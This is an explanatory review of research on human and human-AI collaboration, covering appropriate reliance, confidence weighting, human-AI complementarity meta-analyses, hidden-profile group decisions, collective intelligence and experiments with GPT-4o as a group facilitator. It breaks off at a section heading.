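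Agreements are hardest to keep track of between sessions, when an assistant replaces a long conversation with a short summary. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines whether grounding survives this compression. Suppose an assistant suggests the town hall for the launch, and Nadia changes the subject. A summary that reads "Venue: town hall" would turn the suggestion into a decision, and the assistant might send out invitations next week. An accurate summary, "Suggested the town hall, no answer yet", is only a few words longer. It belongs in a record of what she and the assistant have and haven't settled, not in her profile, because it isn't a fact about her.

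## Knowing when to rely on a partner

Hana and Joel are counting warblers for a bird survey. A small bird crosses the path and disappears into a hedge. Hana thinks it was a willow warbler, and Joel thinks it was a chiffchaff, which looks almost the same. They have to write down one name. They understand each other, but that doesn't tell them whose identification to trust.

Competence is how often someone is right about a given kind of question. Confidence is a person's estimate of the chance that they are right this time. Trust is a willingness to depend on someone. Reliance is what a person does with a partner's contribution. Appropriate reliance means accepting the contribution when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For example, Hana can trust Joel in general and still reject his identification of a particular bird because he had the sun in his eyes.

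To decide well, she needs to know how good she and Joel are at identifying warblers, and how good Joel thinks he is. If he knows he is a beginner and says he is "pretty sure", he probably had an unusually clear view. If he is a beginner who thinks he is an expert, the same words mean very little. Joel needs the same knowledge about her, and an AI system that works with either of them needs it too.

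People find this hard to judge, even about themselves. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* (Frith, 2012) describes an experiment in which researchers secretly corrected some of skilled typists' errors on the screen and inserted others. The typists slowed down after their real errors but not after the inserted ones. Yet many accepted the blame for the inserted errors and never noticed the corrections.

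Judging a partner is no easier, because the same expression of confidence, even a number, can stand for very different degrees of certainty in different people, according to *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence*. People nevertheless tend to believe whoever sounds surer, a habit called the confidence heuristic. It works when confident people are usually right, but when they aren't, a pair can do worse than its members would alone. The psychologist Koriat found this in experiments described in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*.

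### How two people combine what they saw

*Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) studied a laboratory version of Hana and Joel's problem. Two people each saw two brief displays of six striped patches. In one display, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each person privately chose the display that contained it. If they disagreed, they talked until they agreed on a joint answer.

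The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, s, from how sharply their answers changed as the contrast difference grew. In the model, a person's impression, x, is the true difference, d, plus a random error whose typical size is 1/s, so more sensitive people make smaller errors. Confidence is the impression divided by the typical error, or s × x. It averages s × d and has a random spread of 1 for everybody.

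If the partners add their confidences, counting evidence for one display as positive and for the other as negative, the sum averages (s₁ + s₂) × d. Its spread is √2 rather than 2 because independent errors partly cancel. Dividing the average by the spread gives the pair a joint sensitivity of (s₁ + s₂)/√2 per unit of d.

The best rule multiplies each person's confidence by that person's sensitivity before adding. The sum then has a mean of (s₁² + s₂²) × d and a spread of √(s₁² + s₂²), so the joint sensitivity is √(s₁² + s₂²). The table compares these rules with two simpler ones.

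| How the pair settles a disagreement | Joint sensitivity | Partners of 1 and 0.8 | Partners of 1 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Follow the better partner | the larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Add up confidence | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| Weight confidence by reliability | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.28 | 1.04 |

Well-matched partners lose almost nothing by sharing only their confidence. But if the weaker partner's sensitivity is below about 41 percent of the stronger one's (√2 − 1), adding up their confidence is worse than letting the stronger partner decide alone. A listener who hears only a partner's confidence can't tell whether it came from a strong signal and low sensitivity or a weak signal and high sensitivity.

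In the first experiment, 15 pairs with similar sensitivities did better together than their better members did alone. In the second, the researchers secretly added visual noise at random to one partner's display, to both or to neither. When only one partner had the noise, the pairs did no better than their better member alone, and most pairs with a very large gap in sensitivity did worse. The results fitted the formula for adding up confidence and were clearly below what the formula for weighting it predicted.

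Two further experiments separated the effects of talking and feedback. Pairs outperformed their better member when they talked but never learned the right answers, but not when they learned the right answers and could share only their choices. Talk seems to help mainly by conveying confidence, because *Does interaction matter?* found that always taking the more confident answer can produce a similar benefit without conversation.

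In the second experiment, the noise moved between partners without warning, so participants could hardly have learned whose view to discount. But *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) reports the same failure when one partner had the noisy display throughout, again without either being told. Pairs evidently don't discover a difference in reliability just by talking. These experiments don't show whether they would use the information if someone gave it to them.

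### Adding a machine

A machine could help Hana and Joel without identifying any birds itself. It could record each one's private guess and confidence, check them later against recordings of the birds' songs, and tell the pair how much weight Joel's guesses deserve at a given distance. If Hana's sensitivity is 1 and Joel's is 0.3, the formulas give a rise in the pair's sensitivity from 0.92 to 1.04. If Joel's is 0.8, the gain is only 0.01, which may not be worth the awkwardness of telling him that his guesses deserve less weight.

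The machine could also be a third observer. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and errors unrelated to theirs, it would raise the joint figure for Hana and Joel from 1.04 to 1.32, if all three opinions were weighted correctly. This benefit shrinks if both have already checked the same identification app. When they agree, they may only be counting the app's opinion twice. The machine should therefore collect their guesses before showing its own, and keep a record of who has seen what.

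A person working with a machine can have the same problem as a badly matched human pair. If the machine's sensitivity is 1 and the person's is 0.3, and they give each other's confidence equal weight, they will do worse than the machine alone. Human partners come to express confidence in similar ways as they work together, and pairs whose language converges more gain more accuracy. But if a chatbot sounds equally sure about everything, its user can't tell from its wording when it is more likely to be right.

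### Better than the person, or better than both

Now suppose Hana works with only the app, and every bird is one of the two species. Out of 100 birds, she would get 70 right alone and the app would get 80. If their errors are unrelated, the birds divide up like this:

| | App right | App wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hana right | 56 | 14 |
| Hana wrong | 24 | 6 |

They agree on 62 birds, so she has no reason to change those answers. Her score depends on what she does with the other 38, where she is right on 14 and the app is right on 24. If she always follows the app, she gets 80 right, ten more than alone, but her own judgment adds nothing. If she picks between the two answers at random, she gets about 75. To beat the app, she has to keep her own answer on more birds where she is right than where she is wrong. If she keeps it on 10 of the 14 and only 6 of the 24, she gets 84.

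Researchers call it human augmentation when the combination beats the person alone. Complementarity, which many papers call synergy, requires it to beat both the person and the machine. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, write the second condition as two inequalities:

P(final answer right) > P(machine right)

P(final answer right) > P(person right)

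They show that meeting both depends on the partners correcting each other's errors. They call giving up a right answer for the machine's wrong one "detrimental over-reliance", and keeping a wrong answer when the machine had the right one "detrimental self-reliance". They also cite a theorem that a rule based only on the partners' overall accuracies can't generally achieve complementarity. In the example, if Hana knew only that the app is right 80 percent of the time, she would always follow it, so she also needs to know which birds it gets wrong.

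Better machines can make this harder. If the app were right about 95 birds, Hana could correct it on only three or four, and she would have little reason to keep looking for its mistakes. Campagner and colleagues found what they call a "dominance trap" in seven clinical datasets, where a large advantage for the machine could lead people to correct it less. Even with some over-reliance, people and machines could still do better together than either would alone if they made different errors.

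Most experiments have not achieved it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It put the results on a common scale, Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, corrected for small samples. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies.

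| Human and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis, mostly older AI | October 2026 analysis, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The two analyses share hardly any studies, yet they agree. On average, AI helped people, but leaving the task to the person or the AI, whichever was stronger, would have been better still.

The averages hide large differences. In the 2024 analysis, combinations gained 0.46 over the better partner when the person was better and lost 0.54 when the AI was. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together only 69 percent.

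Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Stubbornness can't explain the 90 percent accuracy on the bird task, because people had to defer to the AI in the right places to reach it. It might be a simpler explanation for other results, since people made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems, and sticking to their own answers does little harm when they are the stronger partner.

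Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 result reflects how the experiments were designed as much as it reflects the people in them. They reanalysed the same studies and found that participants typically worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions that gave people the right answer after each case. Without that feedback, participants can't learn where the AI goes wrong.

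When the AI explained its answers but people got no feedback, human-AI combinations did clearly worse than the better partner alone (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was +0.30, though its margin of error included zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so something else about them may explain the difference. Feedback could still plausibly help. The human pairs in Bahrami's experiments managed without it, but they were reading the confidence of another human.

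The 2026 analysis also found that combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task than when both worked on the whole. This too is only a correlation, and it comes from few experiments, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone. Without that score, nobody could have detected complementarity.

Sometimes AI help fails even the easier test. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports this for teams checking whether published social science results could be reproduced.

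The easier test, whether a person does better with the machine than without it, is still the right one when a person has to make the decision anyway, for legal or ethical reasons. It also matters to someone who wants to think a question through, because knowing that the machine would have scored higher alone doesn't help them do that. But a company that claims its users and its software achieve more together than either could alone has to report scores for the users alone, the software alone and the two together.

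### Who gains from working with AI

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) examined what makes some people better at working with AI. It analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, some alone and some with a chatbot. A statistical model estimated the difficulty of each question and each person's ability to work alone and with AI. These two abilities were distinct. GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, raised it by 23. People with low ability gained most but still did worse than those with high ability.

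Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but they measure them against the person working alone. Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?* gives the separate scores as 56 percent for people, 71 percent for GPT-4o and 39 percent for Llama. On those figures, people outscored Llama, so a pair that beat the person also beat Llama. A pair using GPT-4o would have to beat 71 percent. Adding the gain of 29 to 56 gives 85, which is above 71, but the gain is a statistical model's estimate that adjusts for difficulty and ability, so the pairs may not have scored 85.

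The AI's own score also depends on how researchers ask the questions. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used the same two models and the same three subjects. GPT-4o scored only about 50 percent on high-school and college mathematics when it had to answer with a single letter, but it did well when it could answer freely, as it would for a real user. By that fairer standard, in mathematics, people using GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone, while people using Llama did not differ significantly from Llama alone.

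The quality of the model also mattered less once people were involved. When the models answered freely on their own, GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama on average, but when people used them, the gap was 5 to 9 points. Users left things out of their questions, which held back the stronger model. They also caught some mistakes, which helped Llama more because it made more of them.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) offers better evidence that people do more than copy the AI's answers. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, and those who gained most on these questions tended to gain most on the others. This is hard to explain if people were only copying. However, the evidence depends on the model being unable to solve those questions, and a model that fails when it must answer with a single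 letter may succeed in conversation.

People's theory of mind predicted how well they did with AI but not how well they did alone. If theory of mind were only a sign of general ability, it should have predicted both. Some participants began by typing "Help me answer this question" without including the question, as if the chatbot could see their screen. Others said they were bad at mathematics and asked for an explanation fit for a twelve-year-old. The quality of the AI's replies also rose and fell with how much the same person considered its perspective, which a fixed trait can't explain.

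Riedl and Rosas go further and report that AI gave no benefit to people with no theory of mind. That estimate is very uncertain, with a margin of error that allows for a large benefit or a large loss. They also conclude that all the adapting in these conversations was done by the people. (Whether a better theory of mind in the machine improves its help is a separate matter, and the evidence for that was mixed.)

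### What people assume about an AI partner

The 16 professionals in *Compass vs Railway Tracks* had used AI far more than most people, and they did not assume that it could see their screens. Each wrote two briefs for the same long project, one for a colleague and one for an AI system. The brief for the colleague, like a compass, gave the purpose and some open questions and let the colleague decide how to proceed. The brief for the AI was more like railway tracks, with detailed steps and rules about when to stop.

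One participant gave the AI everything in the colleague's brief, plus a page of instructions. The AI had to report at least once a day on what it had learned, where it was stuck and what it would do next, because the participant expected it would otherwise "just steamroll right ahead". Participants trusted a colleague to know the field because someone had checked this before hiring the colleague, but they chose background reading for the AI to keep it from misunderstanding the subject. They also gave the AI much more to read, because they did not want to take up too much of a colleague's attention.

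All of these instructions rest on beliefs about what the partner can and can't do. Some of these beliefs may be out of date, since participants drew on past experience and never ran the briefs. A detailed brief can also keep a user from discovering that a belief is wrong. For example, a user who always sets priorities in advance won't find out whether the AI has become good at setting them.

The study's suggestions for designers would give users better evidence before they commit. An AI could first produce a rough draft of the result, or run quickly through the whole project to expose missing information. It could then check in whenever it meets an ambiguity, as well as at fixed times. Hana would learn more about an app from a trial run on her own recordings than from its average score on other people's.

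### Easy to predict, or good at what we can't do

We can easily judge when to rely on a partner that thinks as we do, because we can guess what it will say and where it will go wrong. But such a partner is less useful. If the app made the same mistakes as Hana, the two would never disagree, and she would still identify only 70 birds out of 100 correctly. The app can correct her only if it differs from her, but the more it differs, the less she can use her own experience to predict when it will fail.

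Collins and colleagues draw this tension as a graph in their paper on long-term partnerships, with ease of prediction on one axis and how well a system makes up for a person's limits on the other. They illustrate it with a student working on a proof. A system at one extreme lists theorems she already knows, while a system at the other produces a dense passage of advanced mathematics that she doesn't know how to use. A good partner would accept her proof sketch and suggest one new lemma that might complete it, which she can try to fit in herself.

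They expect that designers may have to give up some of one quality to get the other. The trade-off looks less severe because Hana only has to foresee the app's mistakes. If she could foresee all its answers, she wouldn't need it. An app that is excellent on songs and poor on birds seen against the light can identify birds she can't and still be easy to use well, because she can leave the songs to it and judge the silhouettes herself. But an update can change where the app fails. If she learned its weaknesses last spring, she may now be overruling it on birds it has since become good at.

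## What is true of a group beyond its members

Hana and Joel had to work out whose judgement to trust. A group can make the wrong choice even when every member is reliable and honest and they all agree.

Suppose Ines, Omar and Petra are choosing a building for a village library. All three know that the old bakery is cheap, central and available next month, and that the mill is larger. Ines knows from a survey that the mill has a new roof. Omar knows from his job at the council that a bus will soon stop outside the mill. Petra has met the mill's owner, who would agree to a ten-year lease.

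| | Merits of the bakery | Merits of the mill | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Ines knows | cheap, central, available soon | large, new roof | Bakery, 3 to 2 |
| What Omar knows | cheap, central, available soon | large, bus stop | Bakery, 3 to 2 |
| What Petra knows | cheap, central, available soon | large, long lease | Bakery, 3 to 2 |
| What they know together | cheap, central, available soon | large, new roof, bus stop, long lease | Mill, 4 to 3 |

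Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a group task whose best answer appears only when members pool facts that each holds privately.

Suppose an assistant has a perfect model of each person and nothing else. If it only counts their preferences, it will recommend the bakery by three votes to none. Weighting each opinion by confidence doesn't help, as it does for two birdwatchers whose errors are unrelated, because these three opinions rest on mostly the same facts. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a similar example about a criminal case. Three people know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows a different fact in the suspect's favour. Each would decide "guilty", so any way of combining their verdicts gives "guilty", although together they know three facts for innocence and two for guilt.

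The assistant can get the right answer by comparing the facts in its models of the three members. The comparison also shows who holds which facts, which no single model contains. But the assistant still wouldn't know what will happen when the three members start to talk.

### Why groups repeat what everyone knows

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, and the others had four each. When every member had read the full descriptions, 83 percent of groups chose A. In other groups, each member read only two of A's good points but all four of his bad ones, though the four members together had the full description. Only 18 percent of these groups chose A, even though the researchers had warned everyone that the others might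 have different information.

Discussion made things worse. In one version of the experiment, it raised the share of members who preferred candidate B from 61 to 75 percent. Afterwards, members also remembered more of the winning candidate's good points, most of which every member had read beforehand. The seven groups that did choose A each happened to start with at least two members who favoured him.

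Groups spend more time on facts that everyone knew beforehand, and those facts influence the decision more than they would if only one person had known them. Myers (2018) calls this the common knowledge effect in *Political Deliberation, Interest Conflict, and the Common Knowledge Effect*.

Part of the explanation is probability. Suppose each member of the library committee mentions any fact they know with probability 0.3. A fact that only Omar knows comes up with probability 0.3, but a fact that all three know comes up unless all three leave it out, so its probability is 1 − 0.7³, or 0.66. On average, the committee will hear 2.0 merits of the bakery and 1.6 of the mill. The mill gets more mentions only if each member brings up at least 63 percent of what they know. Adding three members who know only the shared facts raises a shared fact's probability to 0.88 but leaves that of Omar's fact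 at 0.3.

This calculation assumes that people mention facts at random, but Stasser and Titus argue that people favour facts that support their current preference. They remember these facts more easily, and others expect them to argue for their choice. People also tend to assume that others already know what they know, so Omar may think everyone has heard about the bus.

Repetition can bias people's judgements even without a group discussion. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018) had people listen alone to recorded descriptions of four applicants for a room in a shared flat. Applicant D had six good points and two bad ones, and applicant B had three of each. Without repetition, listeners gave D 60 out of 100 and B 46. When the recording repeated B's good points and D's bad ones in slightly different words, B scored 56 and D 55. Listeners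 who were warned to ignore repetitions still rated B higher, giving B 60 and D 55. An assistant that keeps summarising what a group has said could therefore strengthen this bias, unless it lists each fact once and asks what is missing.

### Agreeing too early

Premature agreement means settling on an option before the relevant facts have come out. If Ines and Petra both start by saying they prefer the bakery, Omar may reasonably infer that they have good reasons and not bother to mention the bus. *Making better decisions in groups* describes the same reasoning in financial bubbles, where traders take other people's purchases as a sign that the buyers know something.

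*'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments on this problem. In one, people solved a hidden profile 61 percent of the time when they didn't know the others' preferences and 28 percent when they did. In another, 40 percent of face-to-face groups found the answer if they exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7 percent of groups that stated their preferences first. Nicholson and colleagues also had groups imagine that their decision had gone badly wrong and look for the reasons, which improved both the exchange of information and the decisions.

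Groups tend to make much better decisions when members share information that only some of them have. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* summarises a meta-analysis of 65 studies, which found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile, where the information is split among members, than when everyone had all the information. According to Nicholson and colleagues, the same analysis found a correlation of 0.56 between the amount of private information groups pooled and the quality of their decisions. In an experiment by Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, groups talked more about shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

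Pooling information isn't always enough. One calculation that Nicholson and colleagues cite suggests that almost half of groups would fail even if they exchanged every fact, because members judge new facts in light of the preferences they came with. A thinking partner therefore needs to track both whether anyone has mentioned a new fact and whether the group has reconsidered its choice since.

### Knowing who knows what

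A group doesn't need every member to know everything. *Shared information, cognitive load, and group memory* points out that giving everyone all the information may overload them. It is often enough for Ines to know that she can ask Omar about buses. Transactive memory is a group's knowledge of who knows what. It differs from the distribution of information, because Omar may know about the bus without anyone realising it. Telling a group who has which information is one of the few remedies that Nicholson and colleagues list as improving both discussion and decisions.

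Transactive memory depends on relationships, so the same people can do better or worse depending on whom they work with. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups of three to identify a suspect. Groups of strangers were the most likely to succeed when everyone had all the clues. When members held different clues, groups in which at least two people knew each other did best and pooled more of what they knew. A model of only each member's ability would not predict this reversal.

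*How do small groups make decisions?* defines a shared mental model as an organised understanding that members have in common, either of the task or of the group itself. The committee could have excellent transactive memory and still lack a shared mental model. If Ines thinks they are choosing a building for two years while the others have a permanent library in mind, they will disagree about the lease and none of them will see why. Members can also share a mental model without realising it, in which case it isn't yet common ground.

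Participation is how the talking is divided among members, and status is how much weight others give to a person's words because of who they are. The two don't always go together. Petra might talk a great deal and have little influence, or she might settle a matter with one sentence because she used to run the library. She may have low status on this committee and high status on another, so her status doesn't belong in a profile that is used for every group.

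### The cost of nested models

Ines might keep quiet about the roof because she thinks Omar has read the survey too. To predict her silence, an assistant needs a model of what Ines thinks Omar knows. The number of such models grows quickly with the size of the group.

For a group of five people, an assistant needs 5 models, one of each member. Each member also has a view of the other four, which adds 20 models. The next level adds 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 more, such as what Ines thinks Omar thinks Petra knows. In general, a group of n people requires n(n − 1)ᵏ models at level k, where level 0 covers the members themselves. A group of ten would require 10, 90 and 810 models at the first three levels.

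Few conversations require a system to keep separate nested models of what each person thinks the others know. If Omar mentions the bus while everyone is listening, what he said becomes common ground, and the nested models of it all have the same content. The system can then replace them with a record of who was present for each statement.

| Summary | What it might show | What an assistant could do |
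|---|---|---|
| Who holds which facts | Only Omar knows about the bus | Ask him about transport |
| What everyone has heard | Nobody has mentioned the lease | Ask what else people know about the mill |
| Who thinks whom an expert | Nobody realises that Omar sees the transport plans | Tell the others what he works on |
| Who has spoken | Petra has said one sentence | Invite her to add something |
| When preferences appeared | All three chose the bakery in the first minute | Suggest comparing facts before voting |
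| What they disagree about | Ines wants low costs and Omar wants space | Keep both priorities visible |

For five people and 20 facts, the first summary is a grid with 100 entries, while the 105 nested models would need 2,100 entries to cover the same facts. The grid is still hard to fill in because real members don't arrive with a list of what only they know. Before the discussion, an assistant could privately ask each member what they know, if they agree to let it use the answers.

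Some summaries need even less information. The facilitator in Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, monitors the conversation for overload, silent members and early agreement, without access to the correct choice of candidate. *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction* goes further and studies a single number for a whole group's interaction, using data that include 68 groups of four. An assistant might be able to use such a number to detect that a discussion is going badly, but not to work out that it should ask Omar about buses.

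Summaries fail when people have reasons to hide what they think. If Petra stays silent because she believes Omar sees her as the owner's friend, inviting her to speak in front of him may make matters worse. The assistant then needs a nested model of Petra and Omar's relationship, but it can build that one without building the other hundred. Mirsky and colleagues similarly suggest that learned approximations and abstractions could reduce the computation needed for nested reasoning.

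### A Bayesian model of 29 teams

In *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, Westby and Riedl (2022) tried to model real groups without going beyond the second level. In their experiment, 145 people in 29 teams of five solved an art theft by text chat. Each question had six clues. Everyone got the first clue, and each of the other five went to a different person. The researchers also varied who could message whom, so some people had four partners and others only one.

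The researchers then gave each person a software agent that read the same messages. The agent keeps one model of its own person's beliefs about the five suspects and one model of each teammate with whom that person can talk. If everyone can talk to everyone, this adds up to 5 models of members and 20 of what one member thinks another believes. The agent updates them with a version of Bayes' rule and then combines them:

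P(suspect) ∝ P(suspect, own model) × Π P(suspect, teammate's model)^α

The symbol Π means that the agent multiplies the terms for all the teammates. The number α sets how much their beliefs count. Suppose there are only two suspects. A player gives the first a probability of 0.6, and her one teammate gives that suspect 0.2. With α = 0, she ignores the teammate and stays at 0.6. With α = 1, she counts both beliefs equally, and the probability falls to 0.27.

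People named the right culprit 66 percent of the time. Given the same clues and messages, the agents did so 77 percent of the time with the settings that worked best on this data. People did worse when they had more partners, even though this gave them access to more clues, while the agents did best with four partners. People also seemed to underuse vague messages such as "maybe not Tuesday". This suggests that it is worth having a machine keep track of who has said what.

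Westby and Riedl also measured how well people chose their messages. A message scores highly if it should surprise the recipient, given what the sender can infer about the recipient's beliefs. Successful teams sent surprising messages early and then confirmed what they had agreed, while weaker teams were still sending surprising messages near the end. Scores from the first quarter of a team's messages explained about 8 percent of the variation in final performance. A common test of social perceptiveness, in which people read emotions from photographs of eyes, explained at most 3 percent in a much larger set of other studies.

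The measure is promising because it works during a conversation, but it explains only 8 percent of the variance, a correlation of about 0.28. Westby and Riedl report the result as statistically significant, though the usual margin of error for 29 teams would include zero. Another measure, based on α, explained 51 percent, but the researchers estimated each person's α from the same final answers they then used it to explain.

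In a simulation, each agent could also pass on one message to each teammate. It chose the message that would bring the teammate's beliefs closest to those of the agent's own person. This raised the agents' accuracy from 77 to 82 percent, while messages chosen at random raised it to 79 percent. No human team received these messages. The researchers coded every chat message by hand, which a language model could probably do now.

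### Are some groups more intelligent than others?

If groups had a general ability of their own, an assistant could measure it once and use it to predict how a group would do on new problems. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues found such an ability in 192 groups of two to five people (*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, 2010). Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, across tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming and moral judgements. A single factor accounted for 43 percent of the variation in scores in one study and 44 percent in the other. In the first study, a group's score on this factor also predicted how well it played draughts against a computer (a correlation of 0.52).

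The average intelligence of the members had a correlation of only 0.15 with this factor, while their average score on the eyes test had a correlation of 0.26. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower (a correlation of −0.41). Groups with more women scored higher, largely because women did better on the eyes test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict the factor.

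Researchers have disputed these findings ever since, including whether the factor appears in all settings. LSE's *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* reports a study that found no such factor in groups using a text-based online tool, whereas *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* found that a single factor explained 41 percent of the variation in groups that communicated only by text. The tasks differed, and *The Task Space* argues that nobody can tell whether such a conflict is a failed replication or a real difference between tasks without common dimensions for describing team tasks, of which it proposes 24.

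Researchers also dispute whether the factor is just the members' own intelligence. In *High-performing teams*, Rowe, Hattie and Munro cite studies in which individual intelligence accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups. But an analysis of 22 studies with 1,356 groups found that how groups worked together mattered more than individual skill, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*. Rowe and colleagues object that this analysis included only studies that used the original team's online tests, and that most of the published studies it left out reached different conclusions. In their own experiment with 29 groups of students, two factors fitted the data better than one.

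Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) defended the general factor in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* against critics who thought the evidence for it insufficient. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) refined the idea in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, which analysed 1,356 groups and found that a general factor with three components, for memory, attention and reasoning, fitted best. This model fitted especially well in established groups, which had had time to develop ways of thinking together.

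The components look more useful to a thinking partner than an overall score, which wouldn't indicate what to do next. The finding about speaking turns is only a correlation, and members may speak equally because they all have something to contribute. In the library committee, getting Petra to speak helps if she mentions the lease, but not if she repeats that the bakery is cheap.

### When the facts are not the problem

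Members of real groups often disagree about what is good, a difficulty that hidden-profile experiments avoid. Stasser and Titus chose candidates' good and bad points using other students' ratings, so participants had little reason to disagree about which were good. The library committee can't simply count merits, because its members may care about different things.

Suppose the three have now shared all the facts and agree that the bakery deserves 9 out of 10 for cost and 4 for space, while the mill deserves 5 for cost and 9 for space. They disagree only about how much weight to give cost and space.

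| | Weight on cost | Weight on space | Bakery | Mill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 80% | 20% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Omar | 30% | 70% | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| Petra | 40% | 60% | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 6.5 | 7.0 |

An assistant that averages the weights will recommend the mill by 7.0 to 6.5. That result depends on Omar's and Petra's priorities outweighing those of Ines, who prefers the bakery by a wide margin, but it can be mistaken for a finding about the buildings. If Ines set up the assistant and it uses her weights, it will recommend the bakery, and the others may not realise why. The assistant would be more honest if it reported that the mill is better unless cost gets more than 56 percent of the weight, and let the committee choose the weights. Mirsky and colleagues similarly object that majority votes and language models used as judges can produce an answer without showing why the opposing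 claims were rejected.

An assistant can often tell a disagreement about facts from one about values by asking what would change someone's mind. If Ines would accept the mill once she knew the council would pay half the rent, somebody should ask the council whether it will. If she would still object because she thinks public money should go to the school, no further fact about the mill will settle the matter, and the committee has to negotiate or vote. Many disputes contain both kinds of disagreement, and people who dislike a conclusion because of their values may also question the facts behind it.

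Conflict can help a group use its information. In an experiment Myers describes, groups choosing an airline pilot discussed more private information and chose better when their members began with different favourites than when they agreed from the start. In his own two experiments, participants had partly conflicting interests, and he found no sign that facts known to only one person had less influence than shared facts. The first had only 39 groups, so it could have missed a modest effect. However, *Too Much Trust in Group Decisions* found that groups pooled information better than betting markets when everyone wanted the same thing, but worse when interests conflicted. Disagreement may make people examine the facts more carefully but also give them a reason to withhold some.

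If an assistant hurries the committee towards a compromise, it may end the argument before Omar has mentioned the bus. Even perfect models of all three members can't determine how much each person's priorities should count.

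## Experiments with AI facilitators in groups

A facilitator steers how a group discusses a question without supplying the answer, for example by asking Omar on the library committee about transport. Most meetings have no facilitator, partly because of the cost. For *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) looked up American facilitators on a listings site and found that the middle half charged between $1,500 and $3,000 a day. Language models cost far less, and researchers have begun to put them into live group chats.

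### More facts, but no better decisions

Alsobay and colleagues put 1,475 people into 281 groups. In each group, five people had ten minutes to choose one of three invented cities for a sporting event. The task was a hidden profile with ten facts about each city. With drawbacks subtracted from merits, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0, but each person's share of the facts made Myloria look best.

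Some groups had no help, and others saw a single message at the start that encouraged them to share what they knew. Some had a sixth person as facilitator, who was an ordinary participant rather than a professional. The rest had GPT-4o. Every 90 seconds it read the whole conversation, including who had said what, and wrote to the group. Its instructions were to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep a tally of pros and cons. Beyond the conversation, it had no information about the cities or about who held which facts.

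| Help | Groups in which everyone added a new fact | Groups whose shared facts favoured Eldoron | Groups that chose Eldoron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| One message | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 63% | 23% |

Groups with GPT-4o as facilitator mentioned 2.9 more facts than groups without help and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator, without sending more messages. The gain seems to have come from people who would otherwise have contributed nothing. GPT-4o addressed somebody by name in 68 percent of its messages, compared with 25 percent for the human facilitators. Some participants appreciated this, but one felt "singled out". GPT-4o's messages averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for the human facilitators, and participants found GPT-4o more distracting.

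None of this improved the decisions. The differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. In most groups with GPT-4o, the facts in the chat were enough to identify Eldoron, yet fewer than a quarter chose it. Facts about Myloria, everyone's first favourite, were more closely associated with the final choice than facts about its rivals. This fits the earlier finding that members judge new facts by the preferences they started with.

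The simple count may also be the wrong standard, since a group that cared most about the weather could reasonably choose Myloria.

### A facilitator that raised the success rate

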